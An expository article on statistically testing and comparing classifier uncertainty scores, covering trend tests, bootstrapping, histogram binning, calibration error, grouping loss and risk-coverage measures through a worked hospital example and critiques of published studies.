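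If the uncertainty score did not predict errors, the result would roughly follow a standard normal distribution and fall beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The hospital's result is 8.6, which would essentially never happen by chance.

A trend can be significant even if the error rate doesn't rise at every step. For example, a score that distinguishes only the most uncertain group from the rest, with 5% errors in nine groups and 55% in the tenth, produces a significant trend. A trend test can also miss a real pattern that isn't a trend, such as errors concentrated in the middle groups.

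### Bootstrapping, and cases that belong together

The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for almost any summary of the groups, such as the last group's error rate minus the first group's. The tester draws 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000 test cases, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester sorts and groups the drawn cases, calculates the difference, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

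The bootstrap handles rare failures poorly because it can only resample failures already in the test set. If the lower half of the list contains no failures, the first group will have none in almost every resample. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 cases. Wilson or exact intervals are better for a single group's error rate.

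The bootstrap is most useful when cases are not independent. Suppose each patient contributes photographs of both eyes, and the classifier always gets both right or both wrong. A group of 100 photographs from 50 patients then provides only as much information as 50 independent photographs. For an error rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 9 percentage points to about 13. The intervals and the trend test above assume independent cases, so they would make the result look more certain than it is.

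The tester can solve this by resampling patients instead of photographs, including all of a patient's photographs each time that patient is drawn. For questions about shared documents, the tester resamples documents. This keeps related cases together even when they fall into different uncertainty groups. The method still needs a good number of patients or documents. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that, with little data, even a standard error adjusted for clustering gave intervals that were too narrow.

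### Testing without groups

Grouping discards information because it treats all cases in a group as equally uncertain. The usual test that keeps this information by using the full ranking is the Mann-Whitney test. It checks whether failures rank higher in uncertainty than correct predictions more often than expected by chance, or equivalently whether the failure AUROC differs from 0.5.

The gain from this depends on the number of groups. If the probability of failure rises steadily along the ranking, a trend test on G equal groups is about as powerful as an ungrouped test on a fraction 1 − 1/G² of the cases. That fraction is 99% for ten groups, so grouping loses little power, but it is 89% for three groups and 75% for two. Grouping loses more if failures are concentrated in a small part of one group.

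An ungrouped test also means the tester doesn't have to choose how to group the cases. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, show that group-based measures of calibration error change considerably with the grouping, and warn that this lets analysts "fudge results", intentionally or not. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) proposes a plot that needs no grouping.

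To draw the curve, the tester goes through the sorted cases and keeps a running total of observed minus expected failures. For a calibration test, the expected number comes from the stated probabilities. The slope between any two points shows how far off those probabilities are on average over that stretch, and perfect calibration gives a nearly flat line.

The same plot works for ranking if the expected number of failures per case is set to the overall error rate, 0.1. In the hospital example, the first 600 photographs contain 24 failures instead of the expected 60, so the curve falls to −36. It then climbs back to zero because the actual and expected totals are equal. The curve falls where the error rate is below 10% and rises where it is above 10%. It is steepest at the end, where the error rate is 30%.

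To judge whether a dip of 36 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the failures among the cases a few thousand times and record the curve's largest distance from zero each time. With 100 failures in 1,000 cases, a score unrelated to the failures would produce a distance above 13 only about 5% of the time. The significance formulas that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give for calibration don't fit this test, because they apply to probabilities stated in advance. Here the overall error rate is calculated from the same cases, which forces the curve to end at zero, so it tends to move less far from zero by chance than it would with probabilities stated in advance.

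### A study with ten failures

A study of genetic disease illustrates how little a small test set can show. Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, trained a network to assign patient records to five categories, including sickle-cell disease and cystic fibrosis, from twelve measurements. They couldn't establish whether the records came from real patients. They ran each of 150 test records through the network 100 times with dropout on, sorted the records by the entropy of the average prediction, and cut the list into three groups of 50:

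| Uncertainty group | Failures among 50 | Error rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Medium | 1 | 2% | 0% to 11% |
| High | 6 | 12% | 5% to 24% |

Keerthana and Hussain conclude that uncertainty is related to correctness, noting that errors were twice as frequent in the high group as in the low one. But the high group had only three more failures than the low group, 6 compared with 3. If one of those failures had fallen in the low group instead, the counts would have been 5 and 4. All three groups' intervals overlap, and the trend test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.23. With only ten failures, the normal approximation used for that p-value is rough. An exact calculation over every way of distributing the ten failures among the 150 records gives 0.32. This means that a score unrelated to correctness would produce a difference this large between the low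 and high groups about one time in three.

They also note that 60% of the failures were in the high group and describe this as more than twice the 33% expected by chance, but it is only 1.8 times. A score unrelated to errors would put at least six of the ten failures in that group about 7% of the time, so this comparison favours the score somewhat more, but is still weak evidence.

The middle group had the fewest errors, which they attribute to the particular test set, and they warn that 50 cases per group is few. That is reasonable, but they treat the comparison between the low and high groups as an answer to their research question, even though those groups are the same size.

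Their average selective risk also supports this. It is the error rate among the records kept, averaged over all levels of coverage, and it comes to 6.62%. Setting records aside at random would give about 6.67%, the overall error rate, so by this measure the uncertainty score was barely better than random selection. Setting aside the high-uncertainty group does raise accuracy on the rest from 93.3% to 96%, but errors among the most certain records keep the selective risk high when coverage is low.

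The score could still be useful. If the true error rates were 6%, 2% and 12%, a study of this size would detect the trend only about one time in five. If those same rates were observed in about 400 records, the trend would just reach p = 0.05, but a study would need about 800 records for an 80% chance of detecting it.

To compare their network's accuracy with other methods, Keerthana and Hussain split all 1,000 of their records into five parts and predicted each part with a network trained on the other four. Those predictions contained about 57 failures. Sorting these predictions by uncertainty would have given a much stronger test and taken almost no extra computing time, since the network trains in half a second. The five networks share much of their training data, so the predictions aren't fully independent, but this is a smaller problem than having only ten failures.

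### A study with a small top group

Fixed score boundaries can leave too few cases in the group that matters most. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that screens for Parkinson's disease using webcam recordings of people smiling, tapping their fingers and reading a sentence aloud. The study measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability over repeated dropout passes and divided the scores into four bands: up to 1.5 percentage points, 1.5 to 3, 3 to 4.5, and above 4.5.

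Accuracy was 87.4% in the lowest band, with a margin of 4.7 points, and 66.7% in the highest. But the highest band contained only 21 of the 320 recording sessions, 7 of them failures, so the exact 95% interval for its error rate is 15% to 57%. According to *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024), most of the literature on calibration plots favours groups with roughly equal error bars. Here the highest band's margin is more than four times the lowest band's.

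Comparing the lowest band with all the others gives stronger evidence of a pattern than the highest band does alone. The margin reported for the lowest band implies that it contained about 190 sessions, of which about 24 (13%) were failures. The study counts 63 failures in all (38 false positives and 25 false negatives), which leaves about 39 in the other 130 sessions, an error rate of 30%. A difference this large between groups of this size would arise by chance about once in 10,000 tests. So there is good evidence that the lowest band is more reliable than the rest, but little evidence that the error rate keeps rising across the higher bands.

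This calculation treats the sessions as independent, as Islam and colleagues do, although the 320 sessions came from 277 people. At least 234 of those people contributed only one session, so repeated sessions probably have little effect on the overall comparison. The effect could be larger in the highest band if several of its 21 sessions came from the same few people. A bootstrap that resampled people instead of sessions would account for the repeated sessions.

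### Planning the number of cases

Islam and colleagues say that they used no statistical method to set the sample size in advance. A rough calculation takes a minute. To estimate an error rate near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a group needs about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

cases. Suppose the hospital expects an error rate of about 30% in its most uncertain tenth and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points. The group then needs 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.0025, or about 323 photographs, and the whole test set needs about 3,230. If the hospital had no idea what error rate to expect, it could use p = 0.5, which gives the largest answer, 385 per group. The Hoeffding bound would require 738.

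Uncertainty scores are usually much easier to obtain than correct answers. If the hospital only wants the error rate in the most uncertain tenth, it can run the classifier on all 3,230 photographs and have doctors label just the 323 in that group. A trend test also needs labels from the other groups, though a random sample from each would be enough.

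## Turning a group's error rate into a probability for a new case

The hospital's table gives error rates for photographs that doctors have already checked. A doctor with a new photograph wants to know how likely its label is to be wrong. The simplest method is to find the group the photograph falls into and use that group's error rate as the probability. This method is called histogram binning. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) traces it to work by Zadrozny and Elkan in 2001.

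### Looking up the rate and checking it

The hospital first splits its labelled photographs at random into two halves, keeping all of a patient's photographs in the same half. Suppose the 1,000 photographs in the earlier table are the first half. The hospital records the cut-off scores that separate the uncertainty groups and each group's error rate. If the last group starts at a score of 0.31 and a new photograph scores 0.35, the photograph's stated probability of error is that group's error rate, 30%. The score can be on any scale, because only its position among the cut-offs matters.

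The hospital uses the second half to check whether the stated probabilities hold. It sorts these photographs into groups with the old cut-offs and compares the new error rates with the old ones. The groups will no longer contain exactly 100 photographs each. The rates won't match exactly, since both are estimates. If the true rate in the last group is 30%, the error rates in two samples of 100 will usually differ by a few percentage points, and about one time in 20 they will differ by more than 13.

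Some versions of the method split the data again, so that different cases set the cut-offs and estimate the error rates. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that a small number of cases is enough for the cut-offs. Gupta and Ramdas found that this extra split noticeably reduced statistical efficiency on a set of credit defaults, and proved that histogram binning has calibration guarantees without it. The hospital can therefore use its whole first half for both the cut-offs and the error rates, but it still needs the second half for the check.

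A probability based on a group's error rate is an estimate, and its uncertainty matters when someone uses it to guarantee a maximum error rate. Suppose the hospital wants the classifier to classify as many photographs as possible on its own, with at most 5% errors. The seven least uncertain groups contain 35 errors in 700 photographs, exactly 5%, but the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below. A safer procedure adds groups one at a time, starting with the least uncertain, and stops before the upper 95% limit on the combined error rate exceeds 5%. This leaves five groups, with 16 errors in 500 photographs and an upper limit of about 4.8%.

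Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often accuracy falls short of what was promised for models that choose among options described in text. In 190 evaluations where old and new cases came from the same source, thresholds based on the estimate alone missed the promised accuracy in 147. Thresholds from Learn then Test, a method that requires a statistical bound, missed it in none. But on items from outside the original data, even the rules with bounds missed it two times out of six, so the probabilities can be wrong when new cases differ from the old ones.

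### Small groups and isotonic regression

A group without failures would give new cases an error probability of exactly 0%, which no finite sample can justify. Smoothing avoids this by adding m imaginary cases that fail at the overall error rate p̄. A group with k failures in n cases then gets the probability

(k + m p̄) / (n + m).

*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* uses m = 1. If the overall error rate is 10%, a group of 100 cases with no errors then gets an estimate of 0.1%. This avoids an estimate of exactly zero but is still optimistic, because the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%. With m = 10, the estimate would be 0.9%. Smoothing changes the estimates for small groups most, because ten imaginary cases barely change a rate based on a thousand real ones.

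Histogram binning can also give a more uncertain case a lower error probability than a less uncertain one. In the genetic-disease study, the low, medium and high uncertainty groups had error rates of 6%, 2% and 12%, which would make medium uncertainty look safer than low. Isotonic regression prevents this by merging the first two groups, which together had 4 failures in 100 records, and assigning 4%, 4% and 12%. Not letting the rates fall was a drawback when the aim was to test whether they rise with uncertainty, but it makes sense here if there is already good reason to expect a rise.

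Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that recalibration that never reverses the order of two cases preserves the ranking, except that it can create ties. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) gives an example from a system that answers research questions. Isotonic regression cut the average gap between the system's stated confidence and its accuracy from 0.325 to 0.164, but average selective risk fell only from 0.079 to 0.076. Because isotonic regression can't reverse the order of any two answers, new ties are a more likely cause of that small fall than better discrimination between right and wrong answers, which is the paper's interpretation.

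### How much of the outcome the groups explain

A lookup table can be well calibrated and still give little information about individual cases. The Brier score measures both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the same whether the event is "this prediction is correct" or "this prediction is a failure".

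If all cases in a group have the same stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ w(p − p̄)² + Σ w(p − q)²

Here w is a group's share of the cases, p its observed error rate and q its stated probability. The first term is the outcome variance, which depends only on the overall error rate. The second is the resolution, the spread of the groups' error rates around the overall rate. The third is the calibration error. A lower Brier score is better, so greater resolution improves the score and greater calibration error worsens it.

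For the hospital, the outcome variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The last group's error rate is 0.20 above the overall rate, so the group contributes 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the resolution. The first group's rate is 0.09 below the overall rate, so that group contributes 0.1 × 0.0081, or about 0.0008. The total resolution for all ten groups is 0.0078. If the hospital states each group's own error rate, the calibration error is zero on these photographs and the Brier score is 0.09 − 0.0078 = 0.0822.

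Error rates rise steeply across the groups, from 1% to 30%, but the groups account for only 8.6% of the outcome variance. Even in the last group, 70 labels out of 100 are correct, so knowing the group is not enough to predict most individual outcomes. A doctor can still find half the errors by rechecking a fifth of the photographs. Referral can work as long as errors are more common in some groups than in others, but resolution is high only when the labels in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

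Part of the measured resolution is also due to chance, because observed error rates vary more between groups than the true ones do. With ten groups of 100 cases and an overall error rate of 10%, a score unrelated to errors would have an average resolution of about 0.0008. That is a tenth of the hospital's figure, and the proportion would be larger in a smaller test set.

### Expected calibration error

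The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups cases by stated probability, takes the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ w |p − q|

An ECE of 0.05 means that stated probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average. It includes nothing about resolution. The hospital could therefore get a perfect result with the uninformative score of 10% for every photograph, because all the photographs would form one group with an error rate of 10%. Compare this with two tables that use the ten groups, one with their actual error rates and one with half of those rates:

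| Stated probability of error | Resolution | Calibration error in the Brier score | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's error rate | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.0822 | 0 |
| Half of each group's error rate | 0.0078 | 0.0044 | 0.0867 | 0.05 |
| 10% for every photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 |

The constant 10% has a better ECE than the halved rates but a worse Brier score, even though the halved rates are all far too low.

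As Brom notes, ECE is also biased upwards when groups are small. On 1,000 photographs, a perfectly calibrated score with the hospital's error rates would have an average ECE of about 0.02 by chance alone. If the stated probabilities were estimated from another 1,000 photographs, chance would raise that average to about 0.03. An ECE of about 0.03 on the second half of the hospital's photographs would therefore be no reason to distrust the table.

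In an early example of histogram binning applied to whole predictions, Oberman and colleagues tested ResNet-152, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They calculated the group rates on half of the test set and checked them on the other half. With the highest softmax probability as the confidence score, accuracy ranged from 99.5% in the most confident group to 21.1% in the least confident. Overall accuracy was 78.3%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.69%.

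They also tried a weak form of dropout, at a setting of 0.005. Its ECE on ImageNet was about 0.012 with 20 groups, so the group rates were nearly as well calibrated as the others. But the groups hardly differed. An accuracy of 78.3% gives an outcome variance of 0.170, and the Brier score was 0.168 for weak dropout and 0.115 for the softmax probability. The softmax groups thus accounted for roughly a third of the variance and the dropout groups for about 1%. Someone who saw only the ECE would have taken the two scores for near equals. (On CIFAR-10, the text gives an ECE of about 1%. A table in the same paper has 11.1%, which conflicts with this and is probably a mistake.)

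Oberman and colleagues proposed an average odds ratio to measure how much error rates differ between groups. For each group, they compare the odds of a correct prediction with the overall odds, dividing the larger by the smaller, and then average these ratios over the groups. If every group had the same error rate, the score would be 1. On ImageNet, weak dropout scored 1.3 and the softmax probability scored 13. But the measure is very sensitive to groups with almost no errors. On CIFAR-10, the softmax probability's odds ratio rose from 5.5 to 26 when they used 100 groups instead of 10, while its Brier score stayed at 0.034.

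For language models too, the confidence score with the lower ECE can have the lower resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared confidence scores on 842 questions, of which Qwen2.5 models answered 28% correctly. With ten groups, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, and agreement among ten sampled answers had an ECE of 0.068. But agreement had a better Brier score and twice the resolution, 0.064 (about 31% of the outcome variance) compared with 0.032 (about 16%). After calibration, stated confidence stayed near the overall accuracy, much like the constant 10% in the hospital. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

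### A group's rate is an average

Suppose one of the hospital's groups has an error rate of 10%, and half its photographs come from a new camera and half from an old one. The classifier might make no errors on the new camera's photographs and misclassify 20% of the old camera's. A stated probability of 10% then matches the group's error rate, but it is too high for every photograph from the new camera and too low for every photograph from the old one. Recalibration can't fix this, because it always gives photographs with the same score the same probability.

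This problem is called grouping loss, the part of the loss that arises because cases with the same score have different true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the variance of those probabilities, which here is 0.01 within the group. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a more extreme example, in which an event has a probability of 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. A constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 is grouping loss. A better score could remove that part, but reducing the remaining 0.09 would require more information about each case.

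Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate grouping loss, although nobody can observe the true probability for a single case. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the cases by confidence score.
2. Use half the data to divide each group into regions of similar inputs whose outcomes differ as much as possible.
3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half.
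4. Subtract the spread that chance would produce, and the spread that comes from pooling different scores in one group.

The result is a lower bound, because cases within a region can still differ from one another. The hospital could do a simpler version by comparing error rates between cameras or clinics within each uncertainty group. It should choose those comparisons in advance.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found substantial grouping loss in most of the networks on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, toys or tattoos. After isotonic regression, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the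 same pattern, with grouping loss on topics absent from its training and no evidence of it on familiar ones. So a group's average is more misleading when the data are unfamiliar. Their estimate of grouping loss is a lower bound, so finding none doesn't prove that a group is uniform.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in large language models too, both in subgroups the researchers defined and in subgroups found by an algorithm. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Its remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups of questions as well as overall. This takes more data than a single table because each subgroup needs enough labelled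 cases of its own.

Miscalibration can account for very little of the error in a model's probabilities. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested models that predict text one character at a time. Recalibration removed less than 1% of the loss that a better model could avoid. Nearly all the rest came from information in the text that the models did not use.

### When better calibration makes the ranking worse

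Histogram binning and isotonic regression do not change the classifier. Other calibration methods change how it is trained, which can damage the ranking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested several of these, including label smoothing, mixup and focal loss, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 100%. Mixup trains it on blends of two images. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

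All three improved calibration, as earlier work had found. But on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the failure AUROC of the ResNet110 network from 0.901 to 0.814 and raised its average selective risk from about 1.0% to 2.6%, although its accuracy barely changed. Mixup lowered the failure AUROC to 0.862. The other two networks tested on CIFAR-10 also got worse with both methods.

Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods reduce confidence on all examples, including easy ones that the network gets right. Average confidence moves closer to average accuracy, which improves calibration. The network also loses information about which images are hard, so the confidence levels of correct and incorrect predictions overlap more.

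Their general claim that popular calibration methods harm failure detection is too strong for focal loss. On ResNet110, focal loss reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7% with almost no change in failure AUROC (0.849 to 0.846), and on CIFAR-10 the failure AUROC rose slightly. The evidence against label smoothing is stronger. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found that selective classification got worse as smoothing increased. To keep the error rate on ImageNet at or below 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image.

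Temperature scaling, a popular method applied after training, divides the network's raw outputs by one constant before the softmax. This can change how cases rank by confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose image A has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, and image B has 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A's highest probability becomes 0.69 and B's becomes 0.82, so B is now the more confident prediction. Oberman and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their comparison because they assumed it wouldn't change the groups, but that assumption doesn't generally hold for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

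The evidence on whether this reordering helps is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that even the best possible temperature improved failure AUROC by less than 0.003, and that a temperature chosen on separate data slightly lowered it. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) found that temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of 484 ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet's larger number of classes may explain part of the difference. Across all the models in that study, better calibration tended to go with better ranking (the correlation between ECE and AUROC was −0.5), but the relationship was reversed among 28 XCiT models (0.76).

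Studies from 2025 and 2026 support a narrower conclusion than that of Zhu and colleagues. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six ways of detecting false statements by language models. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.083, ranked fourth by AUROC, and the method with the best AUROC had an ECE of 0.390. The best method by one measure can therefore be far from the best by the other, but these results don't show that improving one measure worsens the other.

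*CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to give better confidence estimates, comes closer to testing that. On TriviaQA and GPQA, its method had the lowest ECE and a competitive AUROC. On SimpleQA, where the models got few answers right, the larger model had a lower ECE with a rival method but a much higher AUROC with CALIBER. The paper concludes that there is a trade-off between ECE and AUROC when accuracy is low. That is plausible, since a model that is nearly always wrong can achieve a low ECE by stating low confidence every time.

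Calibration can also improve the ranking in a related task, finding wrong labels in training data. Calibrated classifiers did this better in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025). That task ranks examples by how suspicious their recorded labels are, so the result doesn't settle whether calibration helps find a classifier's own errors.

The hospital can first choose a classifier and score based on accuracy and how well the score ranks errors, then calibrate the probabilities with a lookup table from held-out photographs. If it starts by looking for the lowest ECE instead, it may choose a score that ranks errors poorly, and no table based on that score alone can recover the missing information.

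## Comparing two scores or two models

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a newer classifier that makes 50 errors on the same 1,000 photographs, compared with the current classifier's 100. The newer classifier's errors (invented for this example) are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 14, from its least to its most uncertain group. The current classifier's were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15, 20 and 30.

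The newer classifier's error rate rises to only 14% in the most uncertain group, compared with 30% for the current classifier, so its uncertainty score looks less informative on a plot. Most of that difference arises because the newer classifier makes half as many errors. Even if it ranked its errors exactly as well as the current classifier, its rate in that group would be only 15%. Dividing each rate by the classifier's overall error rate helps in this case, giving ratios of 2.8 for the newer classifier and 3.0 for the current one. But the highest possible ratio also depends on accuracy. A perfect score gives a ratio of ten in the most uncertain group if 10% of the labels are wrong, but only five if 20% are wrong.

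Researchers therefore summarize each classifier's result in one number. The common measures treat accuracy differently, so they can disagree about which classifier is better.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC compares every failure with every correct prediction:

failure AUROC = (pairs in which the failure is more uncertain + ½ × tied pairs) / (failures × correct predictions)

The group table gives an approximate value if photographs in the same group are treated as ties and each tie counts as half a pair. Each of the 30 failures in the last group is more uncertain than the 830 correct predictions in the other groups and ties with the 70 in its own, so it contributes 830 + 35 = 865 of 900 pairs. Over all 100 failures, the total is 68,500 of 90,000 pairs, or 0.76. The newer classifier's value is 0.74.

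The newer classifier's uncertainty may therefore be slightly worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions. But with 100 failures, the 95% margin of error on a failure AUROC of 0.76 is about 0.05, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

Failure AUROC is 0.5 for a random uncertainty score and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the model's accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many errors the model makes.

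*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) also reports the share of failures a score misses when it flags 20% of the correct predictions. At the hospital, flagging 180 of the 900 correct labels would also flag about 55 failures, so the score would miss about 45% of the failures. This percentage is easier to explain to a doctor than a failure AUROC of 0.76.

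### The risk-coverage curve and its area

If the hospital sends the 200 most uncertain photographs to a doctor, the classifier handles the other 800, so its coverage is 80%. The error rate among the 800 it handles, called the selective risk, is 6.25% for the current classifier and 3.25% for the newer one. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every possible coverage.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, describe a CIFAR-100 network that misclassified about 29% of the test images, but only about 6% of the half with the highest softmax probabilities. A perfect score would have rejected all the errors first, keeping the selective risk at zero up to a coverage of 71%.

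Geifman and colleagues summarize the curve by its area, the AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage:

AURC = (1/n) Σ (failures among the k most confident cases) / k, for k from 1 to n

The hospital's current classifier has an AURC of about 0.039. A random score would have an AURC of about 0.10, which is the overall error rate. The newer classifier has an AURC of about 0.021.

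Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero, because at high coverage the hospital has to keep some errors. If e is the overall error rate, the perfect AURC is approximately

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e),

which is 0.0052 for the current classifier. Excess AURC is the difference between the actual and the perfect AURC, here 0.034. Geifman and colleagues introduced it so that results from different problems could be compared.

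Subtracting the perfect AURC doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, however. A score that ranks errors at random has an excess AURC of about 0.095 with the current classifier and 0.049 with the newer one, so a lower excess AURC doesn't necessarily mean that a score ranks errors better.

### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted cases. They call the result generalized risk. At 80% coverage, the hospital's generalized risk is 50 errors in 1,000 photographs, or 5%. The area under this curve, the AUGRC, is the generalized risk averaged over all levels of coverage. It depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

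AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the current classifier, this is 0.239 × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.01, or about 0.0265. If the hospital chose its coverage at random, it would accept an average of 26.5 errors per 1,000 photographs, compared with 50 with a random score and 5 with a perfect one.

The formula can also be read in terms of two photographs drawn at random. AUGRC is half the probability that both are failures, or that one is a failure and has a lower uncertainty score than the other, a correct prediction. (Traub and colleagues give this interpretation without the half.)

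### Whether accuracy should count

Bernhardt and colleagues prefer failure AUROC because risk-coverage curves depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty score. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its curve is lower even if it is no better at detecting its errors. Someone could then credit the ensemble's uncertainty score with an improvement that came from more accurate predictions.

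Their experiments, which compared nine ways of scoring confidence on six sets of medical images, support this concern. Ensembles generally classified better than single networks. On microscope images of kidney cells, for example, combining three networks raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%. But neither ensembles nor any other method consistently detected failures better than the ordinary softmax probability.

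Jaeger and colleagues argue that accuracy should count because users want to avoid undetected failures, which a system can reduce by making fewer errors or by detecting more of them. Their warning about methods that add easily detected failures applies particularly to failure AUROC. If a study reports accuracy alongside failure AUROC, someone still has to decide how to weigh the two. Their 2022 paper recommends AURC, a single measure that already includes a weighting.

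A worse classifier can have a higher failure AUROC. Suppose a change in training makes the hospital's current classifier mislabel 50 more photographs, all in the most uncertain group. That group now has 80 failures instead of 30, and the other groups stay the same. The table compares the three classifiers. Higher is better for failure AUROC, and lower is better for the other measures.

| Measure | Current classifier (100 errors) | Newer classifier (50 errors) | Degraded classifier (150 errors) |
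|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.861 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 6.25% | 3.25% | 6.25% |
| AURC | 0.0390 | 0.0208 | 0.0416 |
| Excess AURC | 0.0338 | 0.0195 | 0.0297 |
| AUGRC | 0.0265 | 0.0136 | 0.0290 |

The degraded classifier has the best failure AUROC, although it makes all the errors of the current one and 50 more. The additional errors are easy to detect, so they raise the AUROC. Excess AURC also improves, while AURC and AUGRC correctly get worse.

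The newer classifier illustrates Bernhardt and colleagues' concern. It does better on every measure except failure AUROC, but this doesn't show that its uncertainty score is better, because its advantage comes from making half as many errors.

The two groups partly answer different questions. Bernhardt and colleagues wanted to know which method scores confidence best and kept the classifier the same where they could, so failure AUROC suits their comparison. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to include methods that change the classifier, where failure AUROC alone can mislead. A hospital choosing between complete systems needs a measure that includes accuracy, but it shouldn't use that measure to decide which system has the better uncertainty score.

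### How much a confident error should count

Three of the researchers who recommended AURC also worked on the 2024 study by Traub and colleagues, which rejects it. Their main objection is that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. AURC can improve even when both accuracy and failure AUROC get worse.

They demonstrate this with a toy example of 20 predictions. A similar example has one classifier that fails on its most confident prediction and its two least confident ones, and another that fails on its 10th to 13th most confident predictions:

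| Measure | Failures at positions 1, 19 and 20 | Failures at positions 10 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0.090 |

The classifier with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking gets the better AURC, because the other classifier's most confident prediction is wrong. The selective risk is therefore 100% when the user accepts only that prediction, 50% with two predictions and 20% with five, and all these values enter the average. In AUGRC, the same failure adds only one error in 20 cases at each level of coverage.

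On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy of averaged dropout predictions with a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network to assign some probability to abstaining when it is uncertain. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and a better failure AUROC, but it had a worse AURC because of a few very confident errors. The first four peaks in its risk curve, all within the most confident 27% of images, came from four of its 446 errors.

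The choice of measure changed which methods seemed best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth place to third. To check that the rankings were stable, they repeated them on 500 bootstrap samples.

Some changes in rank were large only because the scores performed almost equally well. On BREEDS, a set of photographs grouped into broad categories, the entropy of dropout predictions fell from fourth place by AURC to ninth by AUGRC. But AUGRC values from fourth to ninth place ranged only from 0.00686 to 0.00698, a difference of less than 2%. A user would hardly notice which of those scores the system used, so the result shows that the choice of measure affects rankings but is weaker evidence of how much it affects people who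 use the classifier.

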